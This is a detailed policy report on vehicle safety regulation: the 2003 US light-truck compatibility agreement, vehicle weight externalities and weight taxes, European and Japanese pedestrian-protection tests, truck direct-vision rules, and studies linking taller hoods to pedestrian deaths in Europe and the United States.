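In early 2003, carmakers were under pressure to make light trucks less dangerous. In January, Runge told reporters that he would forbid his own daughter to drive an SUV, even "the last one on earth". Work Truck's *Automakers Agree to Voluntary Rules for SUV Safety* (2003) reported that the industry's main lobbying group wrote to him on February 14, promising voluntary standards. Less than two weeks later, John McCain, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened its *SUV Safety* (2003) hearing by disclosing that his family owned SUVs.

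The carmakers and IIHS announced the agreement on December 4, 2003. Fifteen companies, representing nearly all of the American market, promised to comply by September 2009. They could lower a light truck's main energy-absorbing structure until it overlapped at least half of the 16-to-20-inch zone in the bumper standard, or they could leave it where it was and add a second structure below it that reached down to 16 inches or lower. They also promised better head protection in side impacts, chiefly from side airbags.

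According to Work Truck (2003), the Cadillac Escalade and Toyota Sequoia would need new designs, while the Ford Excursion, despite its size, already complied. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted a binding rule. Witnesses had told the Senate that rollovers and crashes between mismatched vehicles each killed about 2,000 people a year, but Congress legislated only on rollovers. It ordered NHTSA to write a standard, and the agency required electronic stability control on all new vehicles. Saylor sees this as typical of a system that puts the buyer first, since a rollover mainly endangers the people in the SUV.

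IIHS found early on that when an SUV hit the side of a car, the car driver's risk of death was 47 to 48% lower if the SUV had the new design, according to Work Truck's *Design Changes Help Reduce Deaths in Vehicles Struck by SUVs, Pickups* (2006). Saylor reports that NHTSA's own evaluation in 2012 found an average reduction of only 8% in deaths among car occupants hit by light trucks. For pickups, deaths rose 5%, and more than half of the vehicles studied showed no improvement.

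The extra danger that SUVs and pickups posed to people in cars continued to fall. A 2025 IIHS study compared vehicles one to four years old in two periods. In 2011–16, a collision with an SUV weighing more than 5,000 pounds was 90% more likely to kill someone in a car than a collision with another car. By 2017–22, it was 20% more likely. Pickups went from two and a half times as dangerous as cars to a little less than twice as dangerous.

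IIHS, which helped broker the agreement, attributes these gains largely to redesigned fronts, stronger cars and side airbags. But much of the improvement between the two periods must have come from something other than the new fronts. Every light truck on sale in 2010 complied with the agreement, so from 2014 onward even the oldest vehicles in the sample had the new design. Cars also became slightly heavier, and the share of SUVs weighing more than 5,000 pounds fell from nearly 11% to 7.4%.

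Even so, the agreement is good evidence that carmakers can make their vehicles less dangerous to others without a mandate. They changed the structure of almost every light truck in under six years, and a federal rule might have taken longer. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the companies faced a possible federal rule, the changes were cheap and did not alter the trucks' appearance, and the car occupants they protected were also the companies' customers.

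The agreement did not cover pedestrians. A company could comply by lowering a beam behind the bumper or adding one beneath it, without lowering the hood or softening its edge. It could even make the front of its next pickup taller and still comply.

### Extra weight since 2017

Now that the frames of SUVs and pickups line up better with those of cars, weight accounts for more of the danger that SUVs and pickups pose to people in cars. IIHS estimated how an extra 500 pounds changed the number of driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year in 2017–22, when the average vehicle weighed 4,000 pounds.

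| Vehicle | Starting weight | Deaths among its own drivers | Deaths among drivers of cars it hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | Below average | 17 fewer | Less than 1 more |
| SUV | Below average | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup | Below average | Less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car | Above average | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV | Above average | Less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup | Above average | Less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

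Sam Monfort, the study's lead author, explained that 4,000 pounds matters only because it is the average vehicle weight. A vehicle heavier than that will usually hit something lighter, so more weight adds little protection. In 2017–22, 97% of late-model pickups weighed more than 4,000 pounds, up from 91% in the earlier period.

Batteries can add much more than 500 pounds. The electric GMC Hummer pickup weighs about 9,000 pounds, far above the 6,000-pound maximum in Anderson and Auffhammer's study. IIHS's *As heavy EVs proliferate, their weight may be a drag on safety* concludes that the extra weight will protect the occupants in collisions with other vehicles but endanger the people in those vehicles, and that the effect on pedestrians is less clear. There are still too few crash records for the heaviest electric vehicles to show how much harm the weight of their batteries does.

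### Do buyers really face a prisoner's dilemma?

The arms-race argument requires that extra weight protects each buyer whatever other people drive, and that everyone is worse off if all buyers choose heavier vehicles. Anderson and Auffhammer's results for cars on the road between 1989 and 2005 fit both conditions. Anderson and Auffhammer compare buyers to spectators in a stadium who all stand up, so that nobody sees any better and everyone is less comfortable.

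Many SUV buyers of that period were less protected than they expected. Rollovers were so common that SUV occupants were nearly 11% more likely to die than car occupants in 2003, according to Automotive Fleet (2004). Joan Claybrook, by then president of Public Citizen, told the Senate that SUVs were less safe for their own occupants than midsize or large cars.

In the 2017–22 figures, extra weight gave buyers of lighter-than-average cars and SUVs a lot more protection and added little danger for others. Once a vehicle was heavier than average, more weight endangered others and gave the buyer almost no extra protection, so these figures don't show a classic dilemma either. These averages may partly reflect who drives which vehicles, but they suggest that people who choose a very heavy pickup for safety are making a mistake. Telling them so might change some purchases even if they care only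 about themselves.

An arms race also needs a feedback loop, in which other people's heavy vehicles lead each buyer to choose a heavier one. Duong and Scott say there is "very limited evidence" of this in practice, although Scott had earlier found that news of fatal crashes nearby affected what people bought. Duong and Scott estimated how buyers would respond if safety ratings took weight into account. For every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle, people would choose one about 7 pounds heavier. That increase would lead buyers to add another half a pound, and the total would level off at about 7.5. On that estimate, fear of other vehicles would make people buy heavier ones but couldn't cause a runaway increase in weight.

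### Making owners pay for weight

Even without a runaway race to buy heavier vehicles, owners of heavy vehicles don't pay for the extra harm they cause others. Insurance doesn't correct this, because insurers pay only what a driver legally owes, and choosing a heavy vehicle doesn't count as negligence. White adds that in states with no-fault insurance, owners of light vehicles bear the cost of their own greater injuries. Minimum coverage is also far too low. In 2010, 44 states required no more than $25,000 for each injured person, while the federal government valued preventing one death at $5.8 million. In 2002, one insurer in Missouri charged owners of SUVs and pickups less for liability coverage than owners of cars.

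White proposed higher compulsory insurance coverage, a return to fault-based liability and lower speed limits for heavy vehicles. Higher coverage would help most when a driver is clearly at fault, but it would do nothing about cases where a careful driver's heavy truck makes an otherwise survivable crash fatal.

Anderson and Auffhammer therefore considered charging for weight directly, through a tax on each mile driven. Their calculation multiplies the added risk of a death per collision by the yearly chance of a collision and the value of a life:

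0.0011 × 0.0365 × $5.8 million ≈ $233 a year per 1,000 pounds

At 11,000 miles a year, that is about 2.1 cents a mile. The 2025 figures suggest a smaller charge that starts near the average weight. For heavy pickups, IIHS found 7 more deaths per 500 pounds, or about $81 a year per 1,000 pounds at the same value of life. This estimate leaves out passengers and people in anything other than a car, so the full cost is higher.

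A mileage tax requires the government to record how far each vehicle travels. The economists found that a gasoline tax of about $1 a gallon would charge nearly the same amount, because heavier vehicles burn more fuel. For 95% of models, the two taxes differed by less than 2 cents a mile. But owners of electric vehicles, which include some of the heaviest on the road, would pay no gasoline tax. A charge at purchase or registration would cover electric vehicles and is easier to collect, but it doesn't depend on how far a vehicle is driven. France has taxed heavy new cars by the kilogram since 2022, and Washington, D.C., charges higher registration fees for vehicles over 6,000 pounds.

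Neither kind of charge would give carmakers much reason to protect pedestrians. Anderson and Auffhammer's formula sets the cost of deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists at 1.65 cents a mile for every model, so a carmaker would save nothing by lowering or softening a hood.

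## European and Japanese rules for the front of the car, 1974 to 2026

European governments also began with sharp ornaments. In September 1974, the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a directive on the external projections of cars, the kind of rule that NHTSA later let lapse. Protruding parts had to have edges rounded to a radius of at least 2.5 mm. An ornament standing more than 10 mm above its mounting had to bend, retract or come off under a push of about 100 newtons, the weight of a 10 kg bag. Mercedes-Benz mounted its three-pointed star on a spring-loaded pivot. *Pedestrian impact* (Winter, 2004) reports that Jaguar's leaping cat had almost disappeared from new cars in Europe because it could "act like a spear".

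Rounded edges did not make the engine under the hood or the bumper at knee height less dangerous to pedestrians. Over the next fifty years, European and Japanese regulators learned to measure how hard a car's front hits a head, a thigh and a knee, and set limits on some of those measurements. Carmakers won concessions at almost every stage, and none of the resulting rules limits the height of a car's front.

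### Writing a test for the front of a car

Several European governments set up a joint research committee on safer cars in 1970, which later became the European Enhanced Vehicle-safety Committee (EEVC). During the 1970s, researchers in its member countries collected reports of pedestrian crashes and ran cars into dummies and human cadavers. In 1982, the committee formed a working group on how car design could take pedestrians into account. At the end of 1987, it asked a second group to write tests and pass marks for a car hitting a child or an adult at 40 km/h.

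Researchers decided to fire models of separate body parts at the car rather than drive the car into a pedestrian dummy. McLean gives three reasons. A dummy tumbles differently each time, so two laboratories could get different results from the same car. The researchers would also have needed dummies of many sizes, from small child to large adult, and they doubted that any dummy moved enough like a person.

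The headform test fires a model of a human head at the hood, at the speed and angle of a pedestrian's head in a crash. Engineers find the test area by running a tape from the ground, up over the bumper and back along the hood. A child's head typically lands 1.0 to 1.5 metres along the tape, and an adult's 1.5 to 2.1 metres. The group's final report, in 1994, proposed a 2.5 kg child headform and a 4.8 kg adult headform, both travelling at 40 km/h, with a limit of 1,000 on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) for each.

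It is hard to design a hood that suits both headforms. Suppose the hood pushes back with a steady force and the adult headform scores 1,000. The same force decelerates the lighter child headform 1.92 times as fast. At the same impact speed, HIC is proportional to deceleration to the power of 1.5, so the child headform scores about 2,660. Designers faced this conflict mainly along the line where the child and adult areas met.

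In the upper legform test, a padded tube representing the thigh slides along a guide into the front edge of the hood. Its speed depends on the car's shape, because a low, sloping edge strikes a thigh less squarely than a high, blunt one. The 1994 proposal set limits of 4 kilonewtons for the total force and 220 newton-metres for the bending moment, which measures how strongly the blow bends the bone. A later working group raised these limits to 5 kilonewtons and 300 newton-metres.

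A dummy leg called a legform, with a thigh, a shin and a deformable knee, flew freely into the bumper at 40 km/h. The rules let the knee bend sideways by at most 15 degrees and its two halves slide past each other by at most 6 mm, since either movement tears ligaments. To limit fractures, they capped acceleration at the top of the shin at 150 g. If a vehicle's bumper was more than 500 mm above the ground, its maker could instead use the upper legform, which has no knee and so could not measure knee injuries.

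A third working group reviewed the methods in 1998. It found that the windshield and the pillars beside it caused many injuries but lay outside the test area, and that the hood edge caused a smaller share of injuries than before because cars had become more streamlined. It advised governments that wanted to introduce the tests gradually to start with the head tests, then add the bumper tests, and leave the hood edge until last. This order made sense for the low cars of the 1990s, but the hood edge is one of the most dangerous parts of a tall SUV.

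### Euro NCAP and the pedestrian score

In February 1997, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first ratings, which scored cars on pedestrian protection as well as occupant protection. No European law required cars to pass pedestrian tests until eight years later. Euro NCAP used the EEVC tests, but most cars of the period failed them so badly that a pass mark would not have distinguished a poor design from a very poor one.

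Euro NCAP therefore moved to a sliding scale. A headform impact at 40 km/h earned two points if its HIC was 1,000 or less and none if it was 1,350 or more. An HIC of 1,175, halfway between, earned one point. The test included twelve headform impacts, three upper legform impacts and three legform impacts, for a maximum of 36 points.

At first, carmakers could ignore the pedestrian result without much commercial risk. Euro NCAP gave separate stars for occupants and pedestrians, so a company could advertise five stars for a car that had earned only one or two for pedestrian protection. In 2009, Euro NCAP combined its scores into a single rating. Pedestrian protection counted for a fifth of the total, and a car that did very badly on it could no longer receive five stars. In 2016, Euro NCAP added automatic emergency braking for pedestrians to the pedestrian score. This system brakes for a person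 ahead if the driver doesn't.

### How designers softened the front

The simplest way to pass the head test is to leave space beneath the hood and use metal that gives way. Engineers moved hard components lower, redesigned the hood's inner panel to fold, and put collapsible supports under its hinges and the tops of the fenders. They also added energy-absorbing foam in front of the bumper's metal beam and often a second bar near the ground. The lower bar pushes the shin along with the knee, so the knee bends less.

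More space under the hood can mean a taller car. Jim Hadden of Arup, an engineering firm that helped companies prepare for the rules, told Winter that the first rules might make hoods "a little higher" and bumpers a little lower. Bob Lutz, then General Motors' head of product development, expected European cars to get horizontal hoods and flat, upright fronts. A rule that protects the head could therefore encourage a shape that is worse for the chest and hips. It is unclear how much such rules contributed to the later growth of European hoods, because buyers were also switching to SUVs.

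A pop-up, or active, hood uses a spring or a small explosive charge to create the extra space only when a pedestrian needs it. The supplier Autoliv built a version that used two steel bellows and could distinguish a leg from a lamp post. Autoliv said that in a 40 km/h collision, its hood turned near-certain death into a less than 15% risk of life-threatening injury. That exaggerates the benefit, since most adults survive being hit by an ordinary car at that speed. But pop-up hoods did help cars pass the tests. The Citroën C6 had one in 2005 when it became the first car to earn Euro NCAP's maximum of four pedestrian stars.

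Airbags can cover parts that designers cannot easily soften. Ford built a concept SUV with airbags at the bumper and windshield, which inflated in 50 to 75 milliseconds when a sensor predicted a crash. In 2012, Volvo put a pedestrian airbag into production on the V40 that lifted the hood and covered the base of the windshield and the lower part of the pillars. Few other models have added one since, and cost was already the main objection when Ford built its prototype.

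### What carmakers argued and what they obtained

In July 2001, the European carmakers' association offered to protect pedestrians voluntarily. Its members would design new models to pass a reduced set of tests from 2005, and the full EEVC tests, or something equally protective, from 2010. They would also make anti-lock brakes standard and stop selling rigid bull bars, the metal frames that some owners mount in front of the grille. Safety campaigners and many members of the European Parliament wanted a law, because a company could abandon a promise without penalty. In 2003, the EU adopted a directive that made the requirements binding and kept the 2005 and 2010 dates.

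The first phase was fairly lenient. It used one 3.5 kg headform at 35 km/h, and a third of the hood could score up to 2,000, twice the EEVC's proposed limit. The bumper test allowed the knee to bend 21 degrees instead of 15. The second phase would have imposed all the EEVC limits, but the directive also ordered a study of whether carmakers could meet them.

The companies used that opportunity to object. Roger Putnam, chairman of Ford's British operations, complained in 2004 that some of the measures "defy the laws of physics" and could add €5,000 to the price of a car. Lutz said the first phase had stopped GM from selling the Pontiac Solstice, a low sports car, in Europe, but in 2007 GM began selling the Opel GT there, a closely related roadster with different bodywork. Suppliers and engineering firms thought most manufacturers could meet the first phase without much trouble. They took the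 second more seriously, and Hadden predicted that cars would need 15 to 30 cm of energy-absorbing material, or an equivalent, all over the front.

The higher speed does make the head test much harder to pass. If a hood slows a head at a constant rate, it needs at least 4.8 cm to keep HIC to 1,000 at 35 km/h and 6.8 cm at 40 km/h. Two more centimetres is possible in the middle of a hood, but a limit of 1,000 at every point is harder to meet along the sides and at the hinges, where the structure has to be strong. In the feasibility study, the British laboratory TRL also favoured relaxing some of the requirements.

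The EU replaced the directive with a regulation in January 2009. Carmakers obtained a lower test speed, a wider tolerance on part of the hood and three more years for new models.

| Requirement | Child headform | Adult headform | Speed | HIC limit on the hood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEVC proposal, 1994 | 2.5 kg | 4.8 kg | 40 km/h | 1,000 |
| EU first phase, from 2005 | 3.5 kg | None | 35 km/h | 1,000 on two-thirds, 2,000 on the rest |
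| EU second phase, as planned for 2010 | 2.5 kg | 4.8 kg | 40 km/h | 1,000 |
| EU second phase, as applied from 2013 | 3.5 kg | 4.5 kg | 35 km/h | 1,000 on two-thirds, 1,700 on the rest |

The hood-edge test survived only for monitoring. Manufacturers had to carry it out and report the result, but a car could not fail.

In return, the regulation required brake assist on new cars. Many drivers press the pedal too gently in an emergency, so the system detects a sudden press and applies the brakes fully. If a driver travelling at 50 km/h brakes over the last 10 metres before reaching a pedestrian, the car hits the person at 31 km/h with a deceleration of 0.6 g, and at 22 km/h with 0.8 g. This 9 km/h reduction is larger than the 5 km/h by which the EU lowered the head test speed, so the exchange made sense when drivers braked, though brake assist could not help a pedestrian whom the driver never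 saw.

The 2009 regulation extended the tests to cars of any weight and vans up to 3.5 tonnes, though existing heavy models had until 2019 to comply. The earlier directive had applied only to cars weighing up to 2.5 tonnes fully loaded and vans derived from them, which left out the heaviest SUVs.

Later EU rules have closed some of the other gaps. All new cars must now have automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists. *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a research and campaign group in Brussels, dates that requirement to July 2026. Regulators extended the head test to the windshield on the same timetable but still excluded the pillars.

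### Japan and the global regulation

In Japan, pedestrians accounted for about 30% of road deaths in the early 2000s, compared with a fifth in the EU. The Japanese government's rule tested only head impacts, using 3.5 kg and 4.5 kg headforms at 32 km/h. It applied to new passenger cars from September 2005, and to SUVs and several other types two years later. The lower speed made the test considerably easier than the EEVC's, because a head slowed evenly from 32 km/h needs a stopping distance of only 3.8 cm to stay within a HIC of 1,000. Japan's consumer rating program tested at 35 km/h to reward cars that did better than the rule required.

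Unlike the European rule, the Japanese rule set different headform angles for sedans, SUVs and flat-fronted vans, because a taller front throws the head onto the hood along a different path. Researchers had derived these angles from computer simulations.

Japan also proposed a worldwide standard, and a United Nations group began work on it in 2002. Countries adopted it in November 2008 as Global Technical Regulation No. 9, with head tests at 35 km/h and a leg test at 40 km/h. Its child headform is heavier and its adult headform lighter than in the EEVC proposal, which makes it easier to design one hood that suits both. If the hood pushes back on both with the same force, the child headform's injury score is about 1.5 times the adult's, compared with 2.7 times under the EEVC proposal.

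The drafters left out the upper legform test on the hood edge. McLean quotes them as explaining that its results were "contradictory to the actual situation encountered in many real world accidents". They also doubted that the legform behaved enough like a human thigh, and asked for more research. Their objections were reasonable, but they didn't replace the test. As a result, the regulation that most countries use as a model, including the United States in its 2024 proposal, doesn't limit how hard the hood edge can hit a person.

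Under a global regulation, each government can still decide whether the benefits justify the costs, exempt heavier vehicles, or phase the tests in slowly. The EU now applies a closely related text, UN Regulation No. 127.

### Bull bars

A bull bar can cancel the benefit of a softer car front, because the steel tube hits the pedestrian first. Farmers and off-road drivers originally used the bars to protect radiators from branches and animals, but by 2004 most were ornamental. TRL tested a range of them for the British government and found that manufacturers could make bars that passed the EEVC tests at 40 km/h. This weakened any argument that regulation would amount to a ban. The EU adopted a directive in 2005, and since May 2007 new vehicles have been allowed to carry only bars that pass pedestrian tests. The rule also covers bars sold separately.

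Australia, where collisions with kangaroos give bull bars a real purpose, chose a much weaker standard in 2002. It tests the parts more than a metre above the ground with a child headform at 30 km/h and allows a HIC of up to 1,500. A bar that just met this limit would score about 4,700 at 40 km/h if it stopped the head over the same distance. The standard has no leg test. Neither it nor the European proposal addressed the danger that a high top rail can strike an adult above the pelvis and change how the whole body moves.

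### Do better scores mean fewer injuries?

Johan Strandroth and colleagues (2011) checked whether cars that do better in tests like the headform test injure people less. They matched cars' Euro NCAP scores to the injuries of pedestrians hit by those cars in Sweden. People hit by cars with two pedestrian stars had a 17% lower risk of any permanent impairment, and a 38% lower risk of a fairly serious one, than people hit by cars with one star. The benefit appeared on streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, but there was no significant difference on faster roads. This fits the design of the tests, which imitate collisions at 40 km/h or less.

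Claus Pastor (2013), of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, did a similar analysis with German police records, comparing a car that scored 5 of the 36 points with one that scored 22. The pedestrian's risk of dying fell from 0.58% to 0.37%, and the risk of serious injury from 27.4% to 22.9%. For every 1,000 pedestrians hit, that means about 2 fewer deaths and 45 fewer serious injuries.

Higher-scoring cars also tend to be newer, and newer cars may have better brakes, so some of the difference may come from lower impact speeds. But records from two countries show a difference in the same direction, and the effect on serious injuries is large enough to matter. The studies compare cars with low and middling scores, so they don't show how much further improvement would help.

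European death figures are consistent with a benefit. Pedestrians made up about a fifth of EU road deaths when the first rules arrived, and 18% in a recent breakdown in the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. Pedestrian deaths have therefore fallen at roughly the same rate as other road deaths, while in the United States they rose as occupant deaths fell. However, countries have joined and left the EU since then, and lower speed limits and better crossings could explain much of the difference between the EU and the United States, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the vehicle rules.

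### What the driver can see

A soft front helps only when the vehicle hits someone. In cities, many people die beside or directly in front of a truck whose driver could not see them from a high cab. From 2015 to 2017, heavy trucks covered 4% of the miles driven in London but were involved in 63% of fatal collisions with cyclists and 25% of those with pedestrians.

Truck makers had long relied on mirrors, and later cameras, to cover the blind zone. Researchers at the University of Leeds found in a simulator that drivers reacted about 0.7 seconds sooner to a person they saw directly through the window. At 24 km/h, a truck travels 4.7 metres in that time.

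London's transport authority therefore began rating trucks by direct vision. It calculates the volume of space around the cab that the driver can see through the windows, and gives each model zero to five stars. Since March 2021, every truck over 12 tonnes has needed a permit to enter most of the city. The minimum rating for a permit was one star at first and rose to three in October 2024. Owners of trucks rated below the minimum can still get a permit by adding equipment such as cameras and sensors that warn of people nearby.

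Fatal collisions in which poor visibility from a truck's cab was a factor fell from 12 in 2018 to 6 in 2023, according to Transport for London. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, and traffic also changed during the pandemic. The scheme is still notable because it regulates trucks already on the road. Hauliers with poorly designed cabs must pay for better equipment or lose access to the city, so they bear part of the burden that their trucks' danger places on others.

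UN Regulation No. 167, adopted in 2022, uses a similar measurement of visible space. The EU will require all new trucks and buses to comply from January 2029. No equivalent rule covers SUVs or pickups, even though the hood of a tall one can hide a small child from the driver.

### European cars keep growing

The average hood height of new cars in Europe rose from 76.7 cm in 2010 to 84.2 cm in 2025, about half a centimetre a year, according to *Ever-bigger?* (2026), a study by the European campaign groups Transport & Environment and Clean Cities. Most new models had to pass the pedestrian tests throughout this period, but the rules did not stop the increase because a hood of almost any height can comply if its surface is soft enough.

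The study compares a future in which the average hood height of new cars keeps rising, to 91.8 cm in 2040, with one in which taxes and regulations gradually return it to 77.1 cm. Because old cars stay in use for years, the averages for all cars on the road differ by less, at 86.2 cm and 80.6 cm. The study then applies a finding by the Belgian road safety institute Vias that 10 extra centimetres of hood height raise the risk of death by 27% for a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit by a car. For the 5.6 cm gap between the two averages, the increase is about 14%.

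On this calculation, continued growth would cause 2,570 more deaths in the EU and UK between 2026 and 2040, including those of 79 children. In 2040 alone, 400 more people would die than with smaller cars. Child pedestrian deaths that year would be 39 instead of 28, because the groups used an American estimate that each extra 10 cm raises the risk for children by 81%.

The 2,570 deaths are the difference between a future in which cars grow and one in which they shrink, not a forecast that deaths will rise. The groups assume that collisions will become less common in both. Holding hoods at their present height would prevent only some of the 2,570 deaths. The result depends heavily on the Belgian estimate, which may partly reflect other features of tall vehicles, such as stiffness. Automatic braking could narrow the gap by reducing impact speeds, but the groups left out any extra collisions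 that wider cars might cause, which could widen it.

They propose a maximum hood height of 85 cm for new car types from 2033 and all new cars from 2036. The average hood height of new cars in 2025 was less than a centimetre below that limit, so a large share of current models would probably exceed it. They also want Euro NCAP to rate how well drivers can see young children, and the EU and UK to set a minimum standard for this.

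Legislators have so far preferred rewarding small cars to limiting hood height. In November 2026, three committees of the European Parliament backed incentives for European-built electric cars up to 4.2 metres long, by 105 votes to 39. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026) describes safety measures concerning children left in parked cars and door handles that work in an emergency, but no limit on hood height.

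### Imported pickups and the talks with Washington

Some of the tallest vehicles on European roads have never passed the pedestrian tests. Carmakers normally need type approval, in which an authority checks that a model meets every EU standard before anyone can sell it. Importers of American pickups instead use individual approval, which lets a national authority accept unusual or low-volume vehicles one at a time.

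The German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe obtained inspection reports from several approval offices, in which officials had marked the pedestrian protection requirements "not applicable" without showing how the vehicle offered equivalent protection. The group's *Monster-Pick-Ups aus den USA auf deutschen Straßen* counts about 5,200 individual approvals of Ram pickups in the EU in 2024. German offices issued around 4,700 of them, and roughly 1,000 of the trucks they approved went to the Netherlands.

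Europeans bought about 10.6 million new cars that year, or about 2,000 for every imported Ram, so the growing size of ordinary cars affects far more pedestrians than the imports do. But sales of large American-style pickups in Europe rose 20% in 2024, according to ETSC's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026). Pickups don't need to be exempt from the European pedestrian standards. The Toyota Hilux and Ford Ranger already meet them, T&E's Lucien Mathieu told WardsAuto.

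The European Commission has drafted tighter rules for individual approval. In December 2025, a lobby group for Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, which owns Ram, asked the US government to have the changes stopped, and the American ambassador to the EU took up the complaint in spring 2026. Germany has drafted its own limit of 300 individual approvals a year for each type of vehicle. Deutsche Umwelthilfe considers this too high and says nobody could enforce it, because there is no central register of approvals.

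A trade agreement could make individual approval unnecessary. In a joint statement of August 21, 2025, the EU and the United States said they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. The United States has no pedestrian protection standard for the front of a car, so full recognition would let companies sell American models throughout the EU without any hood or bumper tests. ETSC considers the US standard for automatic braking, due to apply from September 2029, stricter than the European one. It still opposes recognition, and more than 75 organisations and cities signed a joint letter against it, according to Global NCAP's *Accepting lower US vehicle safety standards would put lives at risk*.

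The clause on car standards is in a non-binding text, and the EU and US have acted on tariffs first. On June 25, 2026, EU governments gave final approval to a deal that removes tariffs on American industrial goods and sets a 15% American tariff on most European exports (The Straits Times, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, 2026). On November 30, the US trade representative joined EU trade ministers by video to discuss further cooperation. Rádio RSI English's *EU Trade Commissioner to Resume US Tariff Negotiations* reported the next day that the EU's negotiator had a renewed mandate to prevent further tariff increases, and that governments wanted to keep the American tariff on cars at 15%.

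By early December 2026, the two sides had not announced an agreement on recognising car standards. The Commission has told WardsAuto that it will change both type approval and individual approval to match any agreement they reach.

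## Taller hoods, blind zones and pedestrian deaths in the United States, 2009 to 2026

Unlike Europe and Japan, the United States never adopted pedestrian tests for the fronts of cars. Its pedestrian deaths still fell for decades, then began to rise after 2009. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Pedestrian and Cyclist Safety* (2026) that about 5,500 pedestrians and cyclists died in 2010 and nearly 9,200 in 2024. Over the same period, vehicle occupants' share of all road deaths fell from 71% to 62%, while the share of pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles rose from 15% to 22%.

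NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) reports about 4,300 pedestrian deaths in 2010 and 7,080 in 2024, excluding people in wheelchairs or on scooters. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety offices, includes wheelchair users and gets slightly higher totals. By GHSA's count, deaths peaked at 7,737 in 2022, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) projects 6,732 deaths for 2025, the third annual fall in a row but still 5% above the pre-pandemic level.

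Collisions with SUVs killed 70% more pedestrians and cyclists in 2019 than in 2010, and 27% more in 2024 than in 2020. (NHTSA changed its vehicle categories in 2020, so the two periods can't be combined into one series.) Part of this increase reflects SUVs' growing share of the new-vehicle market, which rose from 30% in 2008 to 48% in 2018. But deaths in collisions with ordinary cars also rose, by 45% between 2010 and 2019, while cars were losing market share. The switch from cars to SUVs can't have caused that rise, so something else was also making American roads more dangerous for people outside vehicles.

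### How much more dangerous is a taller hood?

A tall hood tends to knock a pedestrian down instead of carrying them up onto the car. *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024) estimates how much this raises the risk of death. The three IIHS researchers used police reports of 17,897 crashes in seven states, each involving one passenger vehicle and one pedestrian, and measured the fronts of 2,958 vehicle designs from profile photographs. They excluded vehicles with automatic braking for pedestrians, according to Automotive Dive. By reducing the impact speed, such braking could have made some newer designs look less dangerous than their shape makes them.

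IIHS released the results in November 2023. NY1 (2023) reported that, among vehicles with sloping grilles, those with hoods more than 40 inches (102 cm) high were 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than those with hoods of 30 inches (76 cm) or less. A sloping grille did not make the tallest fronts safer, but IIHS (2023) told NHTSA that boxy fronts of medium height also increased the risk of death. A flat hood raised the risk by 25% compared with a sloping one, whatever the height of the front.

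The lead author, Wen Hu, said there was "no functional benefit to these massive, blocky fronts" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2023). If so, a tall, blunt front is a safety externality but not a risk transfer, because it doesn't make anyone inside the vehicle safer.

In *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, the economist Tyndall (2024) matched a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2016 to 2021 to vehicle dimensions from Canadian government records. Those records don't include hood height, so Tyndall used the height of the bottom of the driver's side window, which isn't comparable with the hood heights that IIHS measured. By Tyndall's measure, the average car in the sample was 106 cm tall at the front and a recent Ford F-150 pickup was 141 cm.

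Each extra 10 cm of front-end height raised the pedestrian's risk of death by 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 34%. Tyndall controlled for the vehicle's speed, the speed limit, daylight, weather, and the age and sex of the people involved. Each extra 100 kg of vehicle weight also seemed to raise the risk by 6.6%, but that effect almost vanished once the model included height and vehicle type. This is consistent with the physics of a collision, because any vehicle already far outweighs a pedestrian and extra weight changes the impact little.

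Police often recorded no estimate of the vehicle's speed. Dropping incomplete records cut the sample from 13,783 crashes to 3,375, and the pedestrian died in 9.1% of the remaining crashes, compared with 6.7% of the full set. The small sample matters most for children. Tyndall's estimate that a hood 10 cm higher raises a child's risk of death by 81%, which European campaigners used in their forecast of child deaths, comes from only 411 crashes and has a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 170%. Taller hoods are plausibly more dangerous to children because children are shorter, but the 81% estimate is very uncertain.

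### The New York Times estimate

In June 2026, The New York Times published an investigation by four of its journalists that combined federal crash records for 2016 to 2024 with commercial data on vehicle dimensions and registrations. beSpacific's *New Study Shows That Tall Hoods Cause Hundreds of Deaths Per Year* reproduces Car and Driver's summary of the findings. Each additional inch of hood height raised the odds of the pedestrian's death by 2.8%, where the odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. For a hood ten inches taller, the effect compounds:

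1.028^10 ≈ 1.32

The odds therefore rise by about 32%. In Tyndall's sample, 8.5% of pedestrians hit by cars died. Multiplying the odds by 1.32 raises that share to about 10.9%, or 24 more deaths for every 1,000 pedestrians hit.

Tyndall's estimate is higher, at about 66% for ten inches, though it uses the height of the side window instead of the hood. The IIHS result is closer to the Times's. Hoods above 40 inches are on average more than ten inches taller than hoods below 30, and at 2.8% per inch, a gap of 13 or 14 inches would produce the 45% that IIHS found.

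The Times journalists then estimated how many people would have lived if hoods had been lower. In one calculation, they lowered every hood by three inches, which reduces the odds of death by about 8%. In the other, they ran 10,000 simulations that gave each vehicle a hood height drawn at random from those of 2002. The table compares their results, averaged over nine years, with Tyndall's.

| Estimate | Imagined change | Fewer pedestrian deaths a year |
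| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | Hood heights of 2002 | About 290 |
| New York Times | Every hood three inches lower | About 340 |
| Tyndall | No front end above 1.25 m | 293 to 509 |
| Tyndall, 2021 study | Cars replace all light trucks in metropolitan areas | 460 |
| Tyndall | Cars replace all light trucks | 749 to 1,179 |

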